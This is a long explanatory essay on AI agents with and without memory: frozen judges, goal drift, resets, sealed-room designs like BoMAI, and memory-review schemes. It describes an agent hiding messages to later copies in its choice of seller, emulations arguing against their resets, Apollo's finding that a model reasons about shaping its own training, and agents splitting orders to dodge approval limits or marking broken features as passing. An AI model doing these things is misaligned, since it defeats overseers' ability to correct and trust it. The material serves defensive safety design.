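A frozen model can be badly wrong about recent events if nobody gives it current information. In January 2026, on the morning news broke that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an editor at Wired asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, attributes the error to the fact that a language model's knowledge stops when its training ends. Claude and Google's model answered correctly, and ChatGPT seemed to have the facts within a couple of hours.

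So the judge needs a briefing, and its ruling $v$ depends on the briefing $b$ as well as on the sealed configuration $c$:

$$v \sim \pi(c, b)$$

Freezing protects the configuration $c$, but whoever writes the briefing $b$ can still influence the ruling without altering the judge. One accurate briefing might begin with the rise in turnout from 60% to 95%, while another, equally accurate, might begin with the fact that few voters could name the party their agent chose.

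### How much the briefing matters

Suttle and Lillis measured how strongly briefings sway AI judges. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that no answer was clearly right. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. Then 20 judge set-ups, using the same models or others, read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by their skill would have picked each about half the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

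Some of that is what a good judge should do, since better arguments deserve to win more often. But giving the advocates the arguments that lawyers had made in the cases barely narrowed the gap. This suggests that the stronger advocates won partly by writing better, not only by finding better points.

The order of the briefing should not matter, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials. They conclude that order has a real effect, because the judges were much more consistent when they read the facts without the arguments, giving their usual verdict 71% to 97% of the time.

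That comparison is a little too generous to the conclusion, because either of two runs can stray from the usual verdict. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, $p$ was 0.97, so chance alone would produce disagreement in about 6% of pairs. The verdict changed in 18%, which points to a real effect of order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, $p$ was 0.92, so chance could produce disagreement in up to 15% of pairs. The verdict changed in only 11%, so there is no sign that order mattered. A saved judge could be fairly robust to reordering, but the institution would have to check the particular model it saved.

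Suttle and Lillis used a harsher test, a one-sided briefing. They asked each model for a verdict on the facts alone, then restarted it with an argument for the other side. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their verdict in 7% to 19% of trials, while several open-weight models did so in more than 80%. Restarting helped some models resist the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when restarted and in 55% when the conversation included its earlier answer. GPT-5.1, however, changed its verdict slightly less often when it could see its earlier answer.

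Experts disagree on these cases, and a briefing would probably have less influence on easier questions. But an institution would use its saved judge mainly for hard ones.

### Telling drift from a proper response to new facts

A judge who has read the briefing will rule differently from one who hasn't, and usually that is the point of the briefing. Finnveden and colleagues give three signs that new information has changed the judge's values instead of merely informing them:

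1. The original judge stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see a contradiction with what the informed judge now wants.
2. A short but faithful summary of the informed judge's wishes or reasoning would convince a less-informed copy that the informed one had broken a rule that the copy never wanted broken.
3. The ruling depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

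If the informed judge approved of abolishing elections, the contradiction would be obvious. To catch subtler contradictions, Finnveden and colleagues would have less-informed copies question the informed judge. Separate, limited AI systems could also search for accurate summaries that would make a fresh copy reject the ruling.

It is hard to define what counts as a faithful summary. A fresh copy told that "the judge has approved a system in which most people don't know whom they voted for" would probably object, but it might change its mind on learning that people can see and reverse their agent's vote at any time. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost any good decision can sound terrible in a summary that leaves out something crucial. They therefore want either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a very high bar for the fresh copy to declare that the informed judge has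 drifted.

One proposed remedy for rulings that depend on the order of the arguments is to start many copies, give each the arguments in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If 80% of possible orders lead to approval and 20% to a ban, there is a 33% chance that five copies all agree, hiding the problem. With 20 copies, the chance is about 1%.

Reordering a briefing can't reveal a fact that every version leaves out. If no briefing mentions that one company makes all the voting agents, 20 copies may agree on a ruling that they would all reject if they knew. Finnveden and colleagues would let the copies advise on how to brief further copies, and one of them might ask who makes the agents. But the copies have the same blind spots, and they can learn only what someone is willing to tell them.

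If some disagreements persist, the institution could choose an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it isn't the best. It could also build weak AI systems that recognise the troublesome information and keep it from the other systems. For the purchasing agent, the cautious option is to hold the order and phone the manager.

### A fixed point of comparison

The frozen judge is useful even if its rulings depend on the briefing, because an institution could ask it the same question a hundred times, under any conditions it chose, and the judge would not change in between. Courts cannot put a new question to the drafters of a constitution as they were when they signed it, so they have to reconstruct what the drafters meant.

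A company can use a frozen copy of its purchasing agent to find out why results have changed. Suppose the agent sent 98 of 100 large orders to the manager in January but only 60 in June. Three comparisons would narrow down the cause.

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| The frozen copy on January's requests, run in January and again in June | A change in the model or its software |
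| The frozen copy on January's requests and on June's | A change in the requests |
| The frozen copy and the persistent agent, both on June's requests | The persistent agent's notes |

If the frozen copy still sends 98 of June's orders to the manager, the company should look at the notes. Without the frozen copy, the manager might reasonably suppose that the orders had become simpler. Even a company that lets its working agents keep their memory therefore has a strong reason to store a sealed configuration.

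The comparison shows that something has changed and roughly where, but not whether the change is an improvement. If the notes record that the manager raised the approval limit in April, the persistent agent is right to send fewer orders for approval, and the frozen copy is out of date. The company can give the frozen copy the same information and run it again, but someone then has to write another briefing by deciding which of the notes count as information.

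### Preserving a mistake

Freezing the configuration preserves a bad goal as well as a good one. A wrong goal can affect every order, unlike a flaw that only some inputs trigger. Suppose the company wrote "a fair price" and the agent takes this to mean the lowest price any certified seller offers. Every restart returns the agent to that interpretation, so it keeps buying the cheapest pads, which wear out in half the time and cost the workshops more over a year than better ones would.

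The methods for detecting drift can make such a mistake harder to correct. Suppose an agent learns from the workshops' records how long the pads last and starts buying more durable ones. A fresh copy is correctly told that the agent now pays 30% more than the cheapest certified offer. Because it still equates fairness with cheapness, the copy judges this a clear breach of the instructions. The three signs compare the agent with its original state, so they can't distinguish a corrected goal from a corrupted one if the original was wrong.

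Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could keep an incoherent value system stable by preventing the reflection that would expose the incoherence. Hiding troublesome information from the judge is therefore especially risky, because the facts that cause the most disagreement may be the ones that reveal the error.

The company can reduce this risk by giving the frozen copy no veto. When the copy flags something the working agent did, a person reviews the full record and decides whether to correct the agent's notes or amend the sealed configuration. In the case of the brake pads, the person would find the workshops' records and change "a fair price" to "the lowest cost over the life of the part". The company would then have to test the new configuration before sealing it, and the old one would no longer be the right standard for judging what the agent pays.

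## How the outside world carries information past a reset

A reset clears the purchasing agent's context but leaves the effects of its actions in place, so earlier episodes can still affect later ones. Monday's order reduces a seller's stock, adds a line to the company's accounts and may improve the manager's opinion of the agent. The fresh copy that starts on Tuesday remembers none of this, but it reads the catalogue, the accounts and the manager's next email.

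### A scientist who starts again every hour

In one thought experiment, researchers find a scientist as ethical as Gandhi and as clever as Einstein, emulate this person's brain on a very fast computer, and ask the emulation to take charge of the world for everyone's good. Power might corrupt even a "Gandhi-Einstein", so the software restores the emulation to its original state after every hour it experiences. Each copy may leave information for the next only as text in a virtual library.

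Critics of the scheme objected that reading the library would take up more and more of the hour. Suppose a copy reads $r$ pages an hour and writes $k$ pages for each hour it works. If every copy reads the whole library first, the share of its hour left for work after $n$ resets is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{r}\right)^n$$

If copies read 60 pages per hour and write one, 36% of the hour is left for work after 60 resets and 5% after 180. Together, the copies never do more than $r/k$, or 60, hours of work, however long the computer runs. Weekly resets would raise the limit to 10,080 hours, but each copy would then have a week to change. An index would help more, because a copy could read only the pages it needs, but no copy would then know everything in the library, and a bad page could go unread for a long time.

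Another objection concerns the emulation's willingness to accept resets. Let $S(t)$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $P(S)$ the chance that a fresh copy accepts its reset in that state. The researchers can pick a scientist who is almost certain to accept at the start, time $t_0$. But the emulation is useful only if it changes the world, and nothing then guarantees that

$$P(S(t)) = P(S(t_0))$$

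An earlier copy might have written a persuasive argument that each reset kills someone, or a plan for preventing the next one. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 in any one hour, then after 10,000 resets, a little over a year of the emulation's time, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy has written such a page, which every later copy can read.

Defenders replied that a mind has much less opportunity to change in an hour than in a thousand years. That is true, but the library keeps growing from one hour to the next. The researchers could censor it if they could keep up, but an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than they do and writes one page per subjective hour would produce a new page every 3.6 seconds of their time.

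### The world as a second memory

The stateless purchasing agent has no library, but its past actions still reach it through its inputs. Let $w_t$ be the state of the world during episode $t$, and $O$ the part of it that the agent gets to see. Leaving chance events aside,

$$x_t = O(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = F(w_t, a_t)$$

where $F$ describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. This has almost the same form as the rule $m_{t+1} = U(m_t, x_t, a_t)$ for a persistent agent's notes. The company can open the notes file and delete it, but most of $w_t$ belongs to other people.

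An agent could leave itself messages without a notes file. If it asks a seller to quote certain terms in the next reply, the copy that opens the reply will read them. Its choice of seller can also carry information. When eight sellers offer equally good terms, picking one conveys $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so 100 such orders convey 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text. Any later copy that can see the order history could decode the message if it used the same code.

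An ordinary purchasing agent has no reason to hide plans for its later runs in emails or in its choices among equal offers. But a company that relies on resets to stop an untrusted agent from passing on plans has to consider these routes as well as the agent's notes. The company could make it harder to hide plans in emails by deleting unnecessary text before they are sent, and it could prevent the agent from hiding them in its choices by having a fixed rule choose among equal offers.

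### Traces on devices and accounts

Most of what passes between episodes is unintended. *Darwin Mobile Agent*, which covers training agents on phones where a social media post can't be taken back, calls a "perfectly clean state" unrealistic. It treats the leftovers as useful because an agent trained among old files and half-finished changes may cope better with real phones.

The leftovers can also complete part of the agent's task. If the task is to create a file that an earlier episode already created, the agent can succeed without doing anything. The researchers' periodic hard resets keep such leftovers from making their limited set of tasks trivial. The same problem would distort a company's tests. If the first order from a trial account saves the right delivery address, 200 correct orders from that account are not 200 independent results.

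For tasks that need preparation or leave side effects, the researchers have the agent set up what the task needs, carry it out, and then return the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it created. The agent must complete each of these three phases before starting the next. This avoids a slow external reset, but it's a poor safeguard against goal drift, because an agent whose aims had shifted during the task would also do the cleanup.

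The purchasing agent leaves traces on sellers' websites. Suppose the quick seller's site lists last month's uncertified pads at the top of "buy again". A fresh copy of the agent has no habit of buying these pads, but it may choose them because they are one click away. The company could open a new account for every episode, though it would probably lose its trade discount. It could also have the harness remove these lists from pages before the agent sees them.

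### Sellers and users who remember

People who deal with a restarted agent still remember how it behaved before the reset. Suppose the agent will pay any price for a set of pads up to a limit between $40 and $60. A seller who halves the range with each offer can find the limit to within a dollar in five tries. A persistent agent might notice the pattern, but one restarted between offers treats each offer as the first. Freezing the agent's policy also helps the seller, because a limit found in March still holds in June.

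Users also adapt. If workshops discover that the agent pays for express delivery whenever a request contains the word "urgent", they will use the word more often. The company's delivery bill will then rise even though the agent's response to each kind of request stays the same.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of change in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Distributional shift is a change in the inputs a system receives, and it is "auto-induced" when the system's own behaviour causes it. The result can be good. A collision-warning system, for example, reduces the number of collisions, which is its purpose.

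In a toy simulation of a news site, built to study a worse case, a user arrived at each step and the system chose an article for the top position. Seeing the article raised that type of user's interest in its topic. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and those who didn't became less likely. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

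The simulation assumed that articles change their readers, so it can't show how strongly real articles do. Under that assumption, though, a recommender with frozen weights would change its audience too, and resetting it wouldn't undo the change, because the change is in the readers.

A company could easily misread such a shift. Comparing the frozen agent's results on January's and June's requests would show the change but not its cause. To find out whether the agent caused it, the company would need to compare these requests with those from workshops that had never dealt with the agent.

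### Learners that invest in their own future

A developer might hope that an agent trained only on its current reward would have no reason to influence later episodes. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner cooperates or defects each round, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
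|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner never saw its previous choice, and training counted only the current reward. Cooperation therefore meant the learner was giving up present reward for later reward, which the designers wanted to rule out.

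Simple training methods almost always produced defection. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their training settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward rule hadn't changed. Learners that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the benefits, so the selection step kept them.

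Systems that only make predictions can behave this way too. In another test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that were each zero on average, so the best prediction was zero for both. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round was always zero. Such a prediction added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removed the first number's variance from the error in the next. Learners did not exploit this under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training.

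In the news simulation, population-based training improved accuracy and made the audience and its interests change faster. It caused more change than ordinary training among learners with accuracy above 60%, but less among weaker learners. This suggests that the problem could grow as systems improve, though the evidence comes from very small networks and a simulated audience.

To remove the incentive, the team rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's cooperation went to another. In most settings, this reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, cooperation still reached 20% with only ten learners and selection after every round, and the method didn't work in the news simulation.

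A company can create the same incentive without noticing. Suppose it restarts the purchasing agent after every order and scores each order separately, but each quarter it compares 20 versions of the agent and keeps the ones with the lowest total bills. A version that overpays a little in January to win a seller's favour in March has an advantage. Drexler's proposal to keep an agent's aims short-term by rewarding only the current task would therefore have to cover how developers choose between versions as well as how they score each task.

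### What reaches the next model through its training data

Resets protect an agent from its own records only while the weights stay the same. If the company trains the next version on logs of past orders, anything in those logs can influence the new sealed configuration. Which logs the company selects matters as much as what they contain.

Suppose an agent skipped the certificate check on 2% of logged orders, and the company trains the next model only on orders that managers rated highly. Managers rated 90% of the unchecked orders highly, because these were quick, and 60% of the checked ones. The check is then missing from about 3% of the training examples. If each new model skips the check at the same rate as in its training data and the company repeats the process, the agent skips it on more than half of orders after ten releases, even though it restarts after every order.

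Logs also record what happened under the old policy, which can be a poor guide for a new one. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. Treating them less aggressively because of the prediction would have harmed them. Likewise, the purchasing agent's logs might show that large orders rarely contain bad parts, because the manager checks every large order. A model trained on these logs could learn that large orders need no checking.

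The agent could also act with its training in mind. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, found that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, unprompted, that its current actions may influence what later training reinforces. According to *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), the model seemed to be protecting what it took to be the developers' goals, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad ones.

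Developers often revise what they want from their models. OpenAI's published specification, for example, aims to cover only the next three months. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the targets developers set for present models will still strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, a goal could outlast the configuration it started in, even if every deployed copy ran for only ten minutes.

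A company can limit how much information gets past a reset by keeping the agent's logs out of training, or by having people check which logs are used. But it can't keep out what the agent has published elsewhere, or what other people have written about the agent, if a later model's developers collect that text from the web.

### Copies that act alike without communicating

Copies can also coordinate when no information passes between them at all. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent must each choose one of ten sellers, and will get a discount if they choose the same one. If each picked at random, they would match 10% of the time. If their shared policy favours one seller with 90% probability and divides the rest evenly, they match about 81% of the time:

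$$0.9^2 + 9\left(\tfrac{0.1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.81$$

Restarting doesn't weaken this kind of coordination, because it returns every copy to the same policy. Persistent agents with different notes would gradually lose it.

The game against a past self shows how such coordination can arise without intention. Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection took place after every round, with no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, and so tends to have a higher reward.

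Q-learning, a standard learning method, behaved similarly without any selection between learners. It estimates the reward for each action, and here it counted only the current round's reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Cooperating earned about 0 in periods when the learner mostly cooperated, and defecting earned about −½ in periods when it mostly defected. The estimates mixed these periods, so the two actions could look equally good.

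In this game, cooperation depended on the learner not seeing its previous choice. If it had seen it, defecting would have earned half a point more whatever that choice was, and the learner would have found out nothing new about the past from its current choice. A restarted agent is in the same position. It has no record of what earlier copies did, so its current inclination is its best evidence about them.

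A capable language model could work this out explicitly. To apply the earlier rule for plans, $pB > K$, a restarted agent can estimate $p$, the chance that it takes the second step, by considering what it would do if it received the later request. Suppose a seller offers a discount in May if the agent pays a high price in March, and promises to mention the deal in its May email. The March copy can expect the May copy to claim the discount, because the May copy will reason the same way. The same reasoning could support a harmful plan whose second step becomes obvious once the first has changed the world.

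Shared policies also make this easier to test. The company can run 100 copies of the agent on the March request and 100 on the May request, and see whether they carry out the plan together. Since copies share their faults, the company should use a different model to check the agent's orders.

### A sealed room

The most thorough attempt to block these routes is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a theoretical design from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). The agent's memory is never reset, so it remembers every past episode, but it chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current one.

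BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give no reward. The operator can therefore act on the agent's advice only after the agent has received all the reward it is trying to get. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

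At the start of episode $i$, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward over the episode's $m$ steps:

$$V^{\pi}(h_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \;\middle|\; h_{<i}\right]$$

Here $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ and $h_{<i}$ is the full history of earlier episodes. The agent keeps learning between episodes by using this history to update the probabilities of many possible models of the world, and it plans with the most probable one. A human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode when the agent expects to learn enough from it, and does so less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, if the true world and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities it considers.

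The outside world still connects the episodes. Advice from episode 5 can change what the operator does that evening, and so what they type in episode 6. But the reward for episode 5 is already settled by then, so the agent gains nothing by trying to influence the evening's events or take over the world.

This argument works only if the agent believes it. Two explanations fit every past reward. The agent may receive what the operator types, or it may receive whatever the computer's memory finally contains. Under the second explanation, the agent might try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory later. The agent can't use its data to rule out the second explanation if nobody has ever altered the memory.

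The design therefore gives models a lower starting probability the more working memory they need during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ cells of memory starts with a probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 20 extra cells to track events outside the room starts about a million times less probable than an otherwise similar model. As long as both predict the past equally well, that ratio stays the same however much experience the agent gathers.

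The main safety theorem states that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i > i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model the agent plans with in episode $i$. A model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause during that episode. So, with a severe enough penalty on memory, the designers can make it as likely as they want that the agent eventually plans only with benign models.

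The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's possible models, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more working memory than the true one. The intuition behind the last assumption is that tracking the room and the outside world together takes more space than tracking the room alone. To test it, Cohen and colleagues compared programs that performed well on ten standard control tasks. Programs for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the program for another task with 24 variables used only 400, and programmers may simply choose wide networks for tasks they expect to be hard. The team calls the evidence preliminary and says a better test would compare each task with a larger one that contains it.

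The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes the agent needs before it becomes safe. Only an informal argument covers the early period, which is that the agent should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

### What the sealed room costs

BoMAI isn't practical, because it would have to consider an enormous number of simulated worlds. Even a workable version would be much less useful than the purchasing agent, because it couldn't search catalogues, email sellers or place orders. The operator would have to bring the offers into the room, read the agent's recommendation, score it and leave to place the order.

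The agent is rewarded before the pads are delivered, so its score can't depend on whether they last. This gives it a reason to recommend pads that look good to the operator, which may not be the best ones. The operator could type in a later episode that the pads had failed, and the agent would learn from this, but its earlier reward would not change. Cohen and colleagues accept this problem because they think an unambitious agent that gives bad advice is safe enough to keep correcting. The operator could ask the agent for a recommendation in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next.

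The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this threat would be credible, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. But avoiding the harm may be difficult if the operator can't tell which ordinary action would cause it.

Building a room that lets nothing out is difficult. The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in the vacuum layers, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The team expects that a country or a large company could afford this, but a lift repair firm clearly couldn't.

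Such a firm could copy the rule about rewards without building the room, for example by scoring each order before the parts arrive. Without the room, the agent would not be sealed off from the outside world, and the rule depends on that seal to be effective. During a three-day negotiation, the agent could ask a friendly seller to praise its work to the manager, and the praise could arrive before the score arrived.

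Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, suggest two ways to get correct answers as well as convincing ones. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the other, the agent tries to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator states the probability $c$ that some event will happen. The agent's objective is to maximise its expectation of

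$$\log c \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad \log(1-c) \ \text{ if it doesn't}$$

If the agent's explanation raises the operator's estimate from 50% to 90% and the event happens, the result improves from −0.69 to −0.11. The agent learns which events have happened from a log that people update between episodes. It models the log as independent of its actions, so it sees no way to improve its results by making the events happen. Cohen and colleagues warn that without the sealed room, even this agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

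## Designs that keep some memory and restart the rest

Few companies could run an agent in isolation, and many would lose too much by restarting it after every task, but they can keep some of its state and discard the rest. Ding and colleagues name five properties that an agent with lasting state should have: its authority doesn't grow on its own, its notes don't spread beyond the users and tasks they came from, a deletion reaches every copy, the origin of each item stays on record, and someone can trace what a rollback has to undo. An agent that resets after each task has all five automatically because no state carries over, but a company that keeps some state has to secure them another way.

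The table compares six designs, which a company can also combine.

| Design | State it keeps | Who may write it | Route left open for drift | Capability recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for every cycle | Task list, progress file, finished work | The agent, in the fields the developer leaves open | Wrong entries that later copies trust | Jobs longer than one context window |
| Outside rules | All notes, plus rules in separate software | The agent writes notes, the company writes rules | Anything the rules allow | Nearly everything memory offers |
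| Admission, expiry and review | Notes that pass a filter or a reviewer | The agent proposes, a person or separate process accepts | Notes that look harmless | Facts, preferences and corrections |
| Retest and rollback | Notes up to the last version that passed | The agent, until a test fails | Changes that the tests don't cover | Learning between tests |
| Supervision by fresh copies | Everything the experienced agent has learned | The experienced agent | Faults that all copies share | Long jobs that need background |
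| Changes approved in advance | Updates that fit an agreed plan | The developer, by an agreed procedure | Updates that pass the tests but shift the goal | Gradual improvement |

### Fresh contexts and hand-over files

Programmers often use a method called the Ralph loop, which Geoffrey Huntley devised for coding agents. As Thoughtworks (2026) describes it, software repeatedly gives the agent the same prompt. Each time, the agent starts with an empty context, picks one task from a written specification, completes it and stops. The next copy sees the specification and the changed code but none of the earlier conversation. Huntley told LinearB that Ralph is "a deliberate attempt to minimize allocation so I never get a compaction event". Allocation here means loading text into the context.

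Every copy reads the original specification file, so the instructions in it aren't lost through repeated summaries. But a rule that a user states halfway through a cycle still disappears unless someone adds it to a file.

Anthropic's version has more structure. According to a summary of its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an initial agent writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features to build. In each later session, an agent reads the progress file and the history of saved changes, builds one feature, tests it in a browser and records the result. The agent may edit only the field on the list that marks a feature as passing, so it can't reword a difficult feature into an easier one. However, it can mark a broken feature as passing, and agents in later sessions will then skip that feature.

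Such resets can also work better than compaction when a model shows "context anxiety", which Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes as hurrying to finish near its perceived context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone wasn't enough. Starting a fresh agent with a structured hand-over solved the problem, but it required extra software and tokens and added delay. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight".

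The resets were judged by how well the agents finished their work. A reset also stops an agent from imitating its own earlier shortcuts, so a company that removes resets because a new model performs well without them loses this protection, perhaps without noticing.

Neither post gives a controlled comparison of resets with compaction. *LoopsBench* (2026) reports results for four coding loops. Ralph solved 7.84% of the tasks, while the best loop, which routed pieces of work to separate workers, solved 24.11%. The best loop also opened about 98 contexts per run, compared with Ralph's 13, so frequent fresh starts can't be the reason Ralph did badly. Ralph's runs averaged 0.17 regressions, where something that had worked stopped working. Two loops that pursue a standing goal averaged 0.13 and 0.34. Ralph's figure may be low partly because it finished less work that could break.

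How much a hand-over file has to contain depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that the later stages of a search task were harder to continue from a compacted history, while coding became more robust, partly because the files already held much of the progress. A summary of the history could still help with coding. The purchasing agent falls between these two cases because its emails remain in the mailbox, but its reason for turning down a seller is lost unless it wrote the reason down.

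### Rules the agent can't rewrite

A company can let the agent keep all its notes and put its most important rules somewhere the notes can't affect. Suppose the manager must confirm orders above $5,000, but the agent has saved a note that "the manager always approves". If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the model has to weigh it against the note. If the ordering software enforces the rule, the agent can't use the note to skip confirmation.

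Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, built a program along these lines. The model only proposes actions. The host program, which runs the agent, checks each proposal against its permissions, asks a person to confirm it where necessary, and records the decision. They don't offer a formal guarantee of safety, and they still want secure tools and defences within the model.

The same separation can protect login credentials. Anthropic used to run the code that Claude wrote in the same container (an isolated computing environment) that held the login tokens for outside services. To get the tokens, an attacker only had to plant instructions in a document that persuaded Claude to read its own environment. Now a separate program keeps the tokens in a vault and calls those services on Claude's behalf, so Claude can't copy a token into its notes or pass one to a seller.

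An outside rule can catch only what its author described in terms that software can check. A purchasing agent that has noted "smaller orders go through faster" may split a $9,000 order in two so that each half falls under the limit. A limit on each seller's weekly total would stop this, but no such rule captures "a fair price". If the agent has drifted towards the quick seller, it can keep overpaying by 10% on every order below the limit. Rules like these cap what a shifted goal can cost, but they don't keep the goal from shifting. With a cap of $20,000 a week, four weeks of undetected drift can involve at most $80,000 of orders.

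Human approval also becomes a less reliable check the more often it is given. A manager who has approved 200 sensible orders will probably look less carefully at the next one, so it helps if the software shows the manager the certificate and the competing offers instead of the agent's summary.

### Deciding which notes survive

A company can also control the notes themselves. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* combines a read-only store for a whole organisation with writable stores for individual users, and logs which agent and session each memory came from. This arrangement keeps one workshop's odd request from changing how the agent buys for the others. Rakuten, a Japanese company that uses the product, credits it with 97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost, but these figures come from a customer endorsement and don't measure whether the agent's goals stayed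 stable.

Choosing what to store is hard because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out, the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on that research, says that Anthropic compared two models playing Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and earned one badge, while Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four. Fable 5 is a much stronger player, so the notes don't explain the whole difference.

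Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to recording only what the game didn't show. Fable 5 could read its money and position off the screen, so it noted the strategies it had tried and the rules it had set for itself. The purchasing agent could likewise look up prices instead of storing them, which would also keep it from acting on outdated ones. But strategies and self-made rules are also the notes most likely to shift an agent's goal.

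Reviewing an agent's notes between sessions can correct some mistakes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a method called dreaming, in which a scheduled process goes through past sessions and stored notes, then corrects and reorganises the notes. Developers can have the updates applied automatically or review each change before it takes effect.

Qubit describes a case from the same game. Claude had to cross a cave from west to east, and used a building beside the western entrance as a landmark. Its notes wrongly put the building on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected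 the mistake. It then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

The review worked because the log contained the correct information. Suppose a seller emails the purchasing agent that an expired certificate "is only waiting for the lab", and the agent records this accurately. The note will match the log even if the seller's claim is false, because the log contains the same email. Comparing notes with logs catches the agent's recording errors, but someone has to ask the lab to find out whether the seller was right.

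Expiry needs no reviewer. The company could have every note lapse after 30 orders, so that a bad one does limited harm. However, a note can extend its own life. If the agent skips a check because of a note and nothing goes wrong, it may write the note again. If it renews the note with probability $r$ each time it is due to lapse after $L$ orders, the note lasts on average

$$\frac{L}{1-r}$$

With $L = 30$ and $r = 0.9$, that is 300 orders. The software can prevent this by dating each note from the original observation and accepting a renewal only with new evidence from outside the agent, such as a new certificate.

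### Going back after a failed retest

A company that can't judge individual notes can test the agent's conduct instead. It saves the notes file at intervals and regularly gives a copy of the agent its original test orders. If the results get worse, it restores the last version of the notes that passed. It has to test a copy so that the tests don't end up in the agent's notes.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) shows why old tasks make a useful test. A coding agent without memory solved 76 tasks on all three attempts. When agents attempted the same tasks with one of five memory systems, inspectors traced 115 failures to something in memory. The agents tended to treat a remembered solution as the answer without checking whether it suited the task, and some kept using it after the evidence pointed against it.

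Drift is hard to tell from bad luck. Suppose a healthy purchasing agent mishandles 1% of test orders and a drifted one mishandles 5%. How reliably a test separates them depends on how many orders it contains and how many failures trigger a rollback.

| Test | Chance of rolling back a healthy agent | Chance of catching a drifted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 orders, roll back at 1 failure | 39% | 92% |
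| 50 orders, roll back at 3 failures | 1.4% | 46% |
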